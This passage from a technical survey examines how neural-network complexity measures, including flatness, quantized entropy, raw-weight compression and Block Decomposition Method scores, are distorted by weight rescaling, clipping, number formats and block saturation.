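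*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that rescaling undermines the usual definitions of flatness. Multiplying the first layer of a ReLU network by α and dividing the second by α shrinks the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the first layer's weights by a factor of α² and increases those for the second layer by the same factor. In the 2-by-2 example with squared-error loss and a perfect fit, an input whose first entry is 1 gives a curvature of 1 along the first neuron's output weight, and the rescaling by 100 raises it to 10,000. Any minimum with nonzero curvature therefore has an equivalent that is as sharp as you like, whether sharpness means the largest curvature or the sum of all of them.

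Two other definitions of flatness also fail. The first measures the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. That region stretches along the whole curve of equivalent weights, and its volume is infinite for every minimum whose layers are non-zero, so all these minima count as equally flat. The second takes the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. If you shrink the first layer enough, the network with that layer set to zero is within that distance, and it has a constant output and a high loss. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem for a variant that searches only a random subset of directions.

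They also found that changing coordinates, so that different parameters describe the same network, can make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) generalized the rescaling result to a class of continuous symmetries. It proved that the sum of the curvatures grows exponentially as you move along such a symmetry, unless the loss has no curvature in the directions that the symmetry rescales.

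Dinh and colleagues accept that the minima that generalized well in experiments tended to be flatter. But their result shows that flatness, as usually defined, is not enough to explain generalization. The same argument applies to every score in the table that changes under rescaling. However, the proofs don't show that ordinary training ever produces the extreme weight settings they use.

### Invariant measures and canonical forms

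One reply is to define flatness so that the rescaling cancels. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, multiply the curvature by the size of the weights. For one layer with weight rows w₁, w₂, and so on, relative flatness is

κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ · Tr(Hₛₜ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of rows, ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ is their inner product, and Tr(Hₛₜ) is the trace of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the two rows. Multiplying the layer by α makes the inner products α² times larger and the traces α² times smaller, so κ stays the same. The exception is rescaling the individual neurons that feed into the chosen layer, and a preliminary step that normalizes those neurons using their variance on the data fixes this. Jacot's measure R, which multiplies each weight by how strongly the output responds to it, benefits from the same kind of cancellation.

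Petzka and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 in different ways to reach 110 minima. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test performance than four other measures, including the weight norm and the ordinary sum of curvatures. The Fisher-Rao norm had the weakest correlation of those four even though it, like relative flatness, is invariant to rescaling, so invariance alone doesn't make a measure informative about generalization.

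Other results also show that flatness doesn't always predict generalization. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) identifies two-layer ReLU settings in which some of the flattest solutions don't generalize. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) cites work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which even invariant sharpness failed to capture the relationship with generalization. Petzka and colleagues' theory requires that small changes in the network's internal features leave the correct label the same, and in their synthetic tests the correlation disappeared when this condition didn't hold.

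You can also make an existing score invariant by taking its lowest value over all equivalent weights. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) does this for a symmetry of classifiers: adding the same vector to the output weights of every class doesn't change the predicted probabilities. The minimum is sometimes easy to compute. The squared norm of a ReLU neuron with input weights w and output weights v, for example, has a minimum of 2|w||v| over rescalings. But nobody can search every equivalent setting of a whole network, so a search for its smallest compressed size gives only an upper bound.

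A canonical form uses a fixed rule to pick one representative from each set of equivalent weights. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) describes how Pittorino and colleagues normalized the hidden units and aligned neurons between networks before measuring flatness. Miyagawa instead treats all equivalent weights as a single point and proves, under several assumptions, that flatness in the resulting space limits how sensitive the function is to its inputs. But that space still needs a measure of distance, and the theory doesn't determine which one to use.

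The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Consider the function 100 relu(x₁) + relu(x₂), computed by two neurons. Three reasonable rules give three effective ranks for W:

- Scaling each neuron's input weights to length 1 gives 2.
- Making each neuron's input and output weights equally large gives about 1.36.
- Scaling each neuron's output weights to length 1 gives about 1.06.

A canonical form guarantees that two networks that differ only by rescaling get the same score. It doesn't determine which score is the right measure of simplicity, and a different rule could reverse which of two functions ranks as simpler.

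*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) uses Riemannian geometry to address the other half of Dinh and colleagues' argument, which concerns changes of coordinates. Curvature depends on how you measure distance between weight settings, so when you change coordinates, you should also convert the rule for distance, called the metric. If you express a weight in units ten times smaller, its numerical value grows tenfold and the second derivative of the loss falls by a factor of 100. The factor that converts squared coordinate differences into squared distances also falls by a factor of 100, so the ratio of the two stays the same. The paper shows that this works for any smooth, invertible change of coordinates if you keep track of the metric.

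Rescaling a neuron, by contrast, moves from one weight setting to another within the same coordinates. With the usual straight-line distance, the metric is the same at both points, so the curvature really does differ. Kristiadi and colleagues say this and leave invariance under symmetry to future work, so their result does not solve the problem shown by the 2-by-2 example, either for flatness or for any other weight score.

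### What training does to equivalent weights

Perhaps the most practical reply is that training favours some equivalent weights over others. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for the original 2-by-2 network and about 10,002 for the rescaled one. It favours the balanced version of each neuron, where the input and output weight vectors have the same length.

In plain gradient descent with small steps, the gradient changes |w|² and |v|² by equal amounts because rescaling doesn't change the loss. Without weight decay, the difference |w|² − |v|² therefore stays at its starting value. With weight decay, it shrinks exponentially, halving about every 3,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. Adam, the standard optimizer for transformers, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so the changes to |w|² and |v|² are no longer exactly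 equal.

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* argues that if a certificate changes under a function-preserving transformation, appealing to how ordinary training behaves cannot make it valid. This is right for certificates, which have to hold for every network they cover, but too strict for empirical evidence. If two groups of networks share an architecture, optimizer, weight decay and training length, and one group consistently has a lower effective rank, neuron rescaling is an unlikely explanation unless something about the tasks made one group's weights less balanced.

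The protection is much weaker when comparing networks trained in different ways. A network trained without weight decay keeps its initial imbalance, but one trained with strong decay loses it. The same problem affects comparisons between an untrained network and a trained one, or between an early checkpoint and a late one.

Weights before a normalization layer are worse, because no balanced version exists. Shrinking them always reduces the penalty without changing the function. The gradient is perpendicular to these weights, so each step of plain gradient descent lengthens them slightly, while weight decay shortens them. The two effects cancel at a norm roughly proportional to the fourth root of the ratio of learning rate to weight decay. If the gradients are otherwise similar, cutting the weight decay by a factor of 16 doubles the norm, even if the network learns the same function.

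Sharpness has a related problem in classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. Chen and colleagues note that networks with large weights can look deceptively flat under this loss, and that networks trained with a penalty on squared weights can be sharper yet generalize better. Ranking training recipes by flatness can therefore give the wrong order for how well they generalize. This isn't purely a case of different weights computing the same function, because larger weights can also change the function by making its predictions more confident.

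Weight decay also penalizes rotated versions of the same weights equally, as Bento and Seabra point out, because rotation doesn't change the sum of squares. They fine-tuned two language models and learned rotations that make the models' internal signals easier to round, without letting the rotations affect the training of the weights. One of the rotations can't be fully folded into the weights, so it remains an extra step when the model runs. On a single 2,048-token passage, perplexity at full precision was 9.56 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B and 4.08 for Llama-2 7B, with or without the rotations. When the weights were rounded to 4 bits, the rotations lowered perplexity from 27.69 to 16.76 for Qwen and from 13.22 to 5.45 for Llama. How much rounding harms a model therefore depends heavily on the choice of rotation, which neither weight decay nor the model's full-precision outputs determine.

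Appealing to weight decay therefore works best for neuron rescaling within a single training recipe. To compare networks trained with different recipes, you can put them all into the same canonical form before scoring them, then repeat the comparison using a second rule for choosing that form. If the ranking reverses, it depends on the rule and can't support a claim about which function is simpler.

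## How weight magnitude and rounding choices move the score

Most scores depend on how the weights are rounded beforehand, so two people who score the same weights can get very different results. A rounding grid has a bin width, a range and a rule for extreme weights. In the study of 100 image models, changing only the rule for extreme weights moved the median score more than training did.

### Fixed grids and the size of the weights

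Suppose you round every weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed bin width Δ. If the bins are narrow, the share of weights in the bin around x is about p(x)Δ, where p is the density of the weights. An ideal code spends −log₂(p(x)Δ) bits on a weight in that bin, which equals −log₂ p(x) − log₂ Δ. Averaging over all the weights gives the entropy per weight:

H ≈ h(W) − log₂ Δ.

The differential entropy h(W) is the average of −log₂ p(x), where p is the probability density of the weights, and it depends on how widely the weights are spread. Halving every weight halves their range and doubles the density at each weight, so h(W) falls by one bit.

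For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the differential entropy h(W) is log₂ σ + 2.05 bits. With σ = 0.02, h(W) is −3.60, and rounding to bins of width 0.001 adds 9.97, so each weight takes about 6.37 bits to encode. Halving every weight while keeping the same bin width reduces this to 5.37 bits. In a network with 10 million weights, that saves 1.25 megabytes, even though the order of the weights and their relative sizes haven't changed.

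The formula is no longer accurate once the weights are about as small as the bins, but the entropy keeps falling. When σ is a quarter of the bin width, 95% of the weights round to zero and the entropy is about 0.3 bits. The rounded network may not work at all at that point, but an entropy score doesn't measure whether it does.

Weight decay alone can therefore look like simplification. DeMoss and colleagues trained their small transformers with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step. If the loss gradient doesn't counteract this, a weight halves about every 690 steps. On a fixed grid, a set of such weights then needs one less bit per weight, whatever the network is learning. The same effect appears in comparisons between training recipes. If weaker weight decay leaves the weights before a normalization layer twice as large, they need one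 more bit each.

The saved bit is a real saving only if the network still works with the same bin width after its weights shrink. Weights before a normalization layer generally need narrower bins. Halving them doubles the relative effect of a rounding error, so the bins have to be half as wide for the same accuracy, which adds the bit back. DeMoss and colleagues make a related distinction between capacity and complexity. In their simplified model, a positive weight with maximum size λ and precision δ can hold log(λ/δ) of information, and weight decay limits λ. But they point out that a network with small weights can still store detail in the finer digits.

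The bin width also affects entropy ratios. Suppose a network's entropy falls from 6.37 to 5.37 bits per weight, or 84% of its starting value. With bins 16 times narrower, both figures rise by 4 bits and the ratio becomes 90%. With bins four times wider, it becomes 77%. The difference is one bit in all three cases, so an entropy ratio is hard to interpret without the bin width.

### Grids that scale with the weights

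You can remove the effect of overall magnitude by fitting the grid to the weights. A b-bit grid of this kind divides the distance from the smallest weight to the largest into equal steps:

Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1).

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues round weights to a grid fitted separately to each layer's weights. If you halve every weight, the bin width halves too. Every weight keeps its place on the grid, so any score computed from the rounded values stays the same.

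The entropy now depends on how large a typical weight is compared with the range, and a single extreme weight can change that range. Among a million weights drawn from a bell curve, the largest is usually about 4.9 standard deviations from zero. An 8-bit grid from the smallest weight to the largest then gives about 6.8 bits per weight. If one weight grows to 50 standard deviations, every bin becomes more than five times wider and the entropy falls to about 4.3 bits, even though the other 999,999 weights haven't changed.

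Clipping protects against this because a grid that covers only the central 99.9% of the weights runs from −3.3 to 3.3 standard deviations with or without the outlier. The table compares the three grids on the same million weights, with σ = 0.02.

| Grid | Bits per weight | After halving every weight | After enlarging one weight to 50σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed bin width of 0.001 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
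| 8 bits over the full range | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| 8 bits over the central 99.9% | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

The last grid cancels the effect of shrinkage only when all weights shrink equally. Weight decay usually shrinks them unevenly, because the loss pushes some of them back up. If one weight in a hundred keeps its original scale and the rest shrink tenfold, the entropy on the clipped 8-bit grid falls from 7.3 to about 5.1 bits. The drop could be real simplification if the network works without the small weights, but entropy alone doesn't show whether it does.

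### How clipping changed the scores of 100 models

By default, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues clip the most extreme 0.1% of the weights in each layer, half at each end, to the edges of an 8-bit grid. With the same trained models, grid and block-based estimate, the median score on the leading binary digit fell from 89% of the score for random weights to 78% when they loosened the clipping, and to 35% when they removed it.

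A bit-plane is the matrix you get by taking the same binary digit of every rounded weight. In the top bit-plane, the digit is 1 for weights in the upper half of the grid and 0 for those in the lower half. When the range is symmetric around zero, this digit is essentially the weight's sign, and the signs of trained weights look much like coin flips. A symmetric range therefore gives a score close to that of random weights.

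Outliers move the midpoint of the range. With one weight at 50 standard deviations, the midpoint is above 22 standard deviations, so every other weight gets a top digit of 0 and the top bit-plane is almost blank. Even if the range runs only from −3.3 to 5 standard deviations, just 20% or so of the weights lie above the midpoint, and the entropy of the top digit falls from 1 bit to about 0.72.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also attribute the lower scores to extreme weights that stretch the range. Random starting weights usually come from a symmetric distribution with few outliers, so looser clipping probably changes their scores much less. If so, most of the fall from 89% to 35% comes from a few extreme weights in the trained models. These outliers are a real difference between trained and untrained weights, but they could appear whether or not a network has found a simple rule.

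None of the three settings is clearly right. Strict clipping changes the largest weights, which may matter a lot to the function the network computes, while no clipping lets a few of those weights determine the whole score.

It also isn't clear whether the models rank in the same order at each clipping setting, because Bakhtiarifard and colleagues sort them afresh each time and don't report a rank correlation between the settings. The order would stay the same if looser clipping lowered all the scores in a similar way, but this seems unlikely if some models have far more extreme outliers than others. Model size doesn't explain much of the order under the default setting, since its rank correlation with the top bit-plane score is only 0.19. Before calling one of these models simpler than another, you would want to check that their order is the same at all three settings.

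### What a lossless compressor finds in raw weights

A weight file's number format largely determines how well it compresses, even if you compress the file exactly as it is to avoid choosing a grid.

Many current language models store weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, which uses one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction. For example, 0.02 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, so the exponent is −6 and the fraction encodes the .28. Halving the weight changes only the exponent, giving 1.28 × 2⁻⁷. *LCT* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying all weights by a power of two shifts every exponent by the same amount, and that other factors do nearly the same. The entropy of the exponents therefore barely depends on the overall size of the weights, so scores computed on raw files mostly avoid the magnitude effect that a fixed grid produces.

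Each exponent covers a doubling of size, and most weights in a bell curve fall within a few doublings, so the exponent is easy to predict. If the standard deviation is 1, about 30% of weights lie between 0.5 and 1 in absolute value, 27% between 1 and 2, and 19% between 0.25 and 0.5. The fraction gives a weight's position within its doubling, and weights are spread almost evenly across those positions.

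Measurements on trained models match this. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, found that language models use only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents, while the sign and fraction bits are close to random. Coding the exponents efficiently shrinks the files by about 30% without changing any output. In *ZipServ* (2026), the seven most common exponents cover 96.4% of the weights in a Llama-3 model and 97.4% in a Mistral model. The seven most common exponents would cover 97.5% of values drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *NeuralZip*, measured about 6.97 bits of entropy in the seven fraction bits.

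| Weights | Entropy of the 8-bit exponent |
| --- | --- |
| Bell-curve noise (Zhu and colleagues) | 2.55 bits |
| Nemotron-H-8B, six largest groups of weights (Zhu and colleagues) | 2.58–2.70 bits |
| Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models (*ZipServ*) | 2.57–2.74 bits |
| Recent language models (Zhang and colleagues) | about 2.6 bits |
| Models tested by Bravo and colleagues | 2.69–3.35 bits |

Zhu and colleagues calculate that bell-curve noise in BF16 needs 10.46 of its 16 bits, a saving of 35%. Trained models compress by 30%, so their exponents are slightly harder to compress than those of pure noise. The 30% saving is useful for storage, but it's no evidence that the models learned anything.

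Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *To Compress or Not?*, interpret predictable exponents differently, as "a statistical law of trained models". They argue that training gives weights heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are common, and that this limits the entropy of the exponents to α/(1 − 2^−α) bits, where α is 2 for a bell curve and smaller for heavier tails. But the limit fails for at least one of these distributions. At α = 1 the formula gives 2 bits, while summing the actual probabilities gives about 3.2. The proof relies on an approximation that holds only for very large weights, but applies it to small ones too. Zhu and colleagues also find that heavier tails make exponents less predictable, with 2.89 bits for a power-law distribution.

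The order of the weights has little effect on how well they compress. Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *ZipNN*, randomly shuffled a model's weights and compressed the exponents again, and the compression ratio changed by at most 0.05%. The compressor was exploiting how often each exponent occurs, not its position. Bravo and colleagues did find some local regularity. Coding neighbouring exponents in pairs saved 0.007 to 0.235 bits per exponent. Some of that saving may arise because neighbouring weights belong to the same layer and so tend to have similar magnitudes.

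File formats can create much larger differences. Hershcovitch and colleagues compressed ordinary BF16 models to about 67% of their size and ordinary 32-bit models to about 83%, because the exponent takes up half of a 16-bit weight but only a quarter of a 32-bit one. Among 32-bit models, BERT compressed to 83.0% and T5 Base to 33.7%. T5 looks far simpler because the last two bytes of each weight compress to nothing. It's essentially a 16-bit model in a 32-bit file, and its compressed size would be the usual 67% of a 16-bit file. Hershcovitch and colleagues call such models "clean" and think they compress further because their weights were rounded or converted from another format after training. Further fine-tuning typically removes this extra compressibility.

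The choice of optimizer can also change the exponent entropy, even when the task is the same. Bravo and colleagues trained four kinds of network for 1,000 steps with four optimizers, using the same starting weights and order of examples. In the fully connected network and the transformers, Adam raised the exponent entropy more than the other optimizers did, while AdamW, which applies weight decay differently, kept it relatively stable.

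This helps explain why the bzip2 size of DeMoss and colleagues' raw weights stayed almost flat through grokking. In the usual 32-bit format, the sign and fraction of each weight take up 24 nearly random bits, and the exponent adds about 2.6. Even if every exponent became identical, the compressed file would shrink by less than 10%. DeMoss and colleagues noticed small dips at around 1,000 steps, when the regularized networks generalized, and call them a "slight hint" of a change. This measurement could hardly have detected the networks simplifying, so the flat line doesn't show that they failed to.

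Bakhtiarifard and colleagues got a similar result with gzip when they trained fully connected networks on increasing amounts of data from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Test accuracy improved, but the gzipped size of the raw weights didn't track it. They report that the trends were easier to see when they applied gzip to the rounded bit-planes, so some of their own score's advantage over gzip on raw weights may come from rounding rather than from the table of small programs.

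### Do the robustness tests settle the matter?

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues ran two tests to check whether rounding distorts their score. In one, they compared ordinary training with quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding so that the network learns to work with rounded weights. They scored both networks on 8 bit-planes.

| Training | Accuracy | Reduction in complexity score |
| --- | --- | --- |
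| Ordinary 32-bit | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Quantization-aware, 32-bit | 86.2% | 96.4% |

The conclusion that there is no significant difference is correct but not very informative. A 32-bit grid has about 4.3 billion values, so rounding to it during training hardly changes the weights. The two networks should therefore be nearly equivalent, and both were rounded to 8 bits in the same way before scoring. A much stronger test would have been to train with 4-bit or 8-bit rounding, then score the weights on the same grid used in training.

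The other test used a grid symmetric around zero, so that outliers on one side couldn't shift the midpoint. They report that the earlier trends persisted in all four fully connected networks. The bit-plane score fell by 90% to 97%, compared with 21% to 41% for the block-based estimate. This is some evidence that the full score doesn't just reflect the signs of the weights. But they kept the clipping at the 99.9th percentile, so the test doesn't address the fall from 89% to 35% in the pretrained models.

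Using the same trained weights in random order as the baseline would remove most of that problem. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues instead divide each trained model's score by the score of freshly drawn random weights, which don't share its outliers. A shuffled copy would have the same range, midpoint and share of ones in each bit-plane as the trained model, whatever the clipping, so a ratio well below 100% would have to come from the arrangement of the weights.

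## Estimates that cut the weights into small blocks

Shuffling the weights doesn't change their entropy, so detecting patterns in their arrangement requires a different kind of score. The Block Decomposition Method (BDM) cuts a binary matrix into small patches, looks up each patch's complexity in a table built with the Coding Theorem Method (CTM), and adds up the values.

### A table built from tiny programs

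If you write a program by flipping coins, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so patterns with short programs come up often. Levin's coding theorem makes this precise. If m(s) is the probability that a random program prints the pattern s and stops, then

K(s) = −log₂ m(s) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that doesn't depend on s.

CTM estimates m(s) with Turing machines, minimal computers in which a head moves along a tape and reads and writes symbols according to a short list of rules. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, describe the procedure:

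1. List the machines with a given number of internal states.
2. Run each one on a blank tape and discard those that never stop. A machine with four states and two symbols that is still running after 107 steps will run forever. For five states, the cutoff is 500 steps.
3. Divide the number of machines that print s by the number that stop. The CTM value of s is −log₂ of this share.

If one in 1,024 of the machines that stop prints a certain pattern, its CTM value is 10 bits.

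The five-state run covered 9.7 trillion machines and took 450 days of computing. Scoring blocks of a weight matrix requires a table of two-dimensional patterns, so Zenil and colleagues also ran machines whose head moves on a grid. They sampled 1.29 trillion of these, which took 1,970 days of computing, and their table covers every binary pattern up to 4 by 4. Tables for much larger blocks are impractical to compute. According to *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), exponentially more computing yields only linearly more and longer strings. Going from 4-by-4 to 5-by-5 blocks also raises the number of patterns from 65,536 to 33.6 million.

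The main published criticism concerns the constant in the coding theorem. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, argues that this constant is much larger than 100 bits, because the proof uses a complicated decoding machine, and that CTM leaves it out even though the patterns are tiny. The table values do look inflated, since the 12-bit string 010101010101 gets 27 bits. Vitányi calls the approach "only suggestive" and says nobody can prove it correct as it stands.

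Zenil and colleagues had already conceded that such constants can be arbitrarily large in practice. They defend the method empirically, reporting a near-perfect match between CTM values and the number of instructions in the machines that print each string. They also report similar rankings from other sets of Turing machines and from a different model of computing. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) also tests whether ordinary compressors do less well on strings with higher CTM values once the strings are joined together.

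This is decent evidence that the ranking of small patterns doesn't depend much on the choice of machine. But it doesn't determine the constant, and weight scores usually appear as ratios, which a constant can change. If two matrices contain the same number of distinct patterns, adding the same amount to every table value moves the ratio of their scores toward 100%.

### From blocks to a whole matrix

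To score a larger binary matrix X, BDM cuts it into blocks that don't overlap, looks up each distinct block r once, and adds the logarithm of the number of times it occurs, n_r:

BDM(X) = Σ [CTM(r) + log₂ n_r], summed over the distinct blocks r.

An 8-by-8 matrix splits into four 4-by-4 blocks. Suppose they are A, A, B, A, and the table gives 25 bits for A and 30 bits for B. Then A contributes 25 + log₂ 3 = 26.6 bits, B contributes 30 + log₂ 1 = 30 bits, and the score is 56.6. With four different blocks worth 25, 30, 30 and 30 bits, the score would be 115.

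The formula uses the number of As but not their positions, so A, A, B, A and B, A, A, A get the same score. You would need another 2 bits to say which of the four positions holds B. That hardly matters for four blocks, but in a large matrix the positions can hold nearly all the information. Take a million blocks, half of them A and half B. If they alternate like the squares of a chessboard, a short program can print the matrix. If coin flips decide the order, any description needs nearly a million bits. BDM gives both matrices the same score of under 120 bits.

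For the same reason, BDM misses any pattern larger than a block unless the pattern also makes blocks repeat. Zenil and colleagues point out that the score stays the same when you rearrange the blocks. Letting the blocks overlap reduces the problem, but it systematically overestimates complexity because it counts almost every entry many times.

Papers often describe BDM as an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity. *Navigating the Boolean Hypercube* (2026), which scores networks with two-valued weights, says that the bound holds "up to logarithmic terms". An earlier paper, *An Algorithmic Information Calculus for Causal Discovery and Reprogramming Systems* (2017), has the inequality the other way round, with BDM below Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem that Zenil and colleagues prove is

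K(X) ≤ BDM(X) + O(log² |A|) + ε,

where A is the set of all possible arrangements of the blocks and ε is the total error of the table values. The correction is logarithmic in the number of arrangements, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of blocks. Its logarithm can therefore be about as large as the matrix itself.

### What happens when every pattern has appeared

There are only 65,536 binary 4-by-4 patterns, so a large matrix eventually contains nearly all of them. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues call this saturation. If m blocks are independent and all H patterns are equally likely, the expected share of patterns that appear is

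1 − (1 − 1/H)^m ≈ 1 − e^(−m/H).

For H = 65,536, this reaches 90% at about 151,000 blocks, or 2.4 million weights. After that, most new blocks repeat earlier ones, and the score grows mainly through the logarithms of the counts.

The effect is easiest to see with random bits, whose true complexity is almost certainly within 20 bits of their length. In a sample of 1.29 trillion machines, a pattern that at least one machine prints has a value of at most log₂(1.29 × 10¹²), or about 40.2 bits. The table below assumes this maximum for every pattern, so the real scores would be lower.

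| Random bits | Share of patterns that appear | Highest possible BDM score | Score as share of true length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 61% | 1.64 million bits | 164% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 2.84 million bits | 28% |
| 100 million | all | 3.07 million bits | 3.1% |
| 1 billion | all | 3.29 million bits | 0.3% |

The 100-million-bit matrix has 6.25 million blocks, so each of the 65,536 patterns occurs about 95 times. The table values add up to at most 2.64 million bits, and the logarithms add 65,536 × 6.57, or 0.43 million bits. Doubling the matrix adds only one bit per pattern, or 65,536 bits in total, although the true complexity rises by 100 million bits.

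So for a large matrix, BDM on its own is not an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity. It misses at least 97% of the bits here. The theorem still holds because it allows for the more than 99 million bits needed to specify the arrangement of the blocks, which the score leaves out.

Zenil and colleagues say that BDM approaches Kolmogorov complexity in the best case and block entropy in the worst, and *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy* (2024) repeats this. Their theorem limits the difference between BDM and block entropy to a constant times the logarithm of the number of blocks. But the constant can be as large as the sum of the whole table, which is millions of bits, so the two values need not be close. For 100 million random bits, the block entropy is 16 bits per block, or 100 million bits in total, and BDM is close to neither figure. Once the table is fixed, both measures depend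 only on how often each pattern occurs, but they weight those counts differently, since a rare pattern adds about as much to BDM as a common one.

A saturated score can therefore fall even if the bits stay in completely random order. If 20% of the 100 million random bits are ones, instead of 50%, patterns with many ones become so rare that only about 45,000 of the 65,536 patterns appear. If all patterns have the same table value, the score drops by about 35%. This probably partly explains why looser clipping lowered the scores of the 100 image models so much, since outliers shift the share of ones in the top bit-plane.

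Sakabe and colleagues knew that BDM behaves more like entropy in larger networks, so they shrank their images of digits to 10 by 10 pixels. In their smallest network, BDM had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.81 with training loss, compared with 0.45 to 0.53 for block entropy. In their largest, the correlations were closer, at 0.91 for BDM and 0.85 to 0.87 for block entropy. That network has only about 21,600 weights, or 1,350 blocks, which is too few to use every possible block pattern, so something else must have narrowed the gap. In the control with random labels, entropy did slightly better than BDM. Sakabe and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that BDM's advantage depends on real structure in the data, but they ran the control at only one network size.

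### Reusing code between blocks

BDM also counts two distinct blocks in full when one is a simple variation of the other, for instance with all its zeros and ones swapped. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a refinement, BDM 2.0, that counts the full value only for a chosen set of representative blocks. For every other block, it counts the shortest description of how to derive that block from a representative. The derivation can use either the blocks themselves or the programs that print them, which can differ in a single bit even when their outputs look unrelated.

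The paper proves that BDM 2.0 exceeds the old score by at most a fixed overhead, and that it is lower whenever reuse saves more than this overhead. Finding the best set of representatives is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. The paper outlines how BDM 2.0 could be computed but doesn't include a working implementation. An implementation would need new tables for the complexity of one pattern given another, and computing these for all pairs is impractical beyond very small patterns.

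For large weight matrices, the refinement leaves the main error in place. It would lower the random matrix's 3-million-bit score but still omit the 99 million bits needed to specify how the blocks are arranged. When Sakabe and colleagues compare the two versions with true Kolmogorov complexity, they first add the bits for the arrangement to both. They also say BDM 2.0 can still give the same value to different arrangements of the same blocks, and that it has the same entropy-like limit for large objects.

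### QuBD: one bit-plane at a time

BDM needs binary input, but ordinary weights aren't binary, and keeping only their signs would discard their magnitudes. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues scored the 100 image models with the Quantized Block Decomposition method (QuBD), which rounds the weights to b binary digits, splits them into b bit-planes, one for each digit position, applies BDM to each plane and adds up the results. For example, the 4-bit values 4 and 13 are 0100 and 1101 in binary, so their bit-planes, from the top digit down, are (0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 1).

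Two of their three propositions concern the digits that rounding discards. Let w be d weights with B digits each, q the same weights with only the top b digits, and R the complexity of the discarded digits once q is known. The first proposition is

K(w) = K(q) + R + O(log(Bd)), with 0 ≤ R ≤ (B − b)d + O(1).

The second result is that keeping one more bit-plane can't increase R, apart from a logarithmic term. (The third is the saturation formula.) Both follow from the standard rule that describing two things takes as many bits as describing the first and then describing the second given the first. They are correct, but they concern true Kolmogorov complexity and don't show that BDM estimates any of the planes well. R can also be large, because scoring only the top 8 digits of 32-bit weights leaves out up to 24 bits per weight, although most of those digits are probably noise.

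Adding up the planes also assumes that they are independent. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, in which case the sum counts shared information more than once. The assumption is clearly false for weights that follow a bell curve. On their default grid, which runs from about −3.3 to 3.3 standard deviations, weights just above zero start with the digits 10 and weights just below zero start with 01. About 90% of the weights fall into these two groups, so the second bit-plane is mostly the first with zeros and ones swapped. Given the first plane, the second takes only about 0.47 bits per weight to describe, but QuBD scores it as if the first plane were unknown.

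QuBD therefore overcounts information that the planes share and, in large layers, undercounts by leaving out most of the information about where the blocks go. Saturation matters even at modest sizes. The study's largest fully connected network has 13.7 million weights, 8.4 million of them in a single layer. If the digits in one bit-plane of that layer were coin flips, their BDM score would be at most about a third of their true length.

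Bakhtiarifard and colleagues did run a test with a known answer. They took ordered synthetic objects made of eight symbols and moved a growing share of the symbols to random positions. The symbol counts stay the same, so any rise in the score must come from the loss of order. QuBD's score rose by more than the score from signs alone, from one-bit rounding, or from writing all the digits out in one long string. For large objects, they say that even a few percent of the theoretical increase is enough to tell the ordered and shuffled versions apart. That fits the arithmetic above, since completely shuffling 100 million equally common symbols adds as much as 300 million bits, and three saturated planes can account for at most about 9 million of them, or 3%.

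QuBD can therefore detect strong order in objects much larger than its blocks. But the test used synthetic objects, and real weights may have much weaker order.

### The same weights in a different layout

Convolutional layers process images with kernels, small grids of weights (often 3 by 3) that slide across the image. A layer has one kernel for every pair of input and output channels, so its weights form a four-dimensional array, which must be flattened into a matrix before BDM can cut it into blocks. By default, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues put all the kernels that feed one output channel in one row, keeping each kernel's weights together. They also tried four other layouts of the same rounded weights. The table shows the largest change in the score ratio on any bit-plane, in percentage points. A dash means the layout did not change any layer.

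| Layout | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EfficientNet-B0 | MobileNetV3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One row per input channel | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| Closest to a square | 0.4 | 0.1 | – | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Each kernel as a square patch | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weights of each kernel spread apart | 12.5 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

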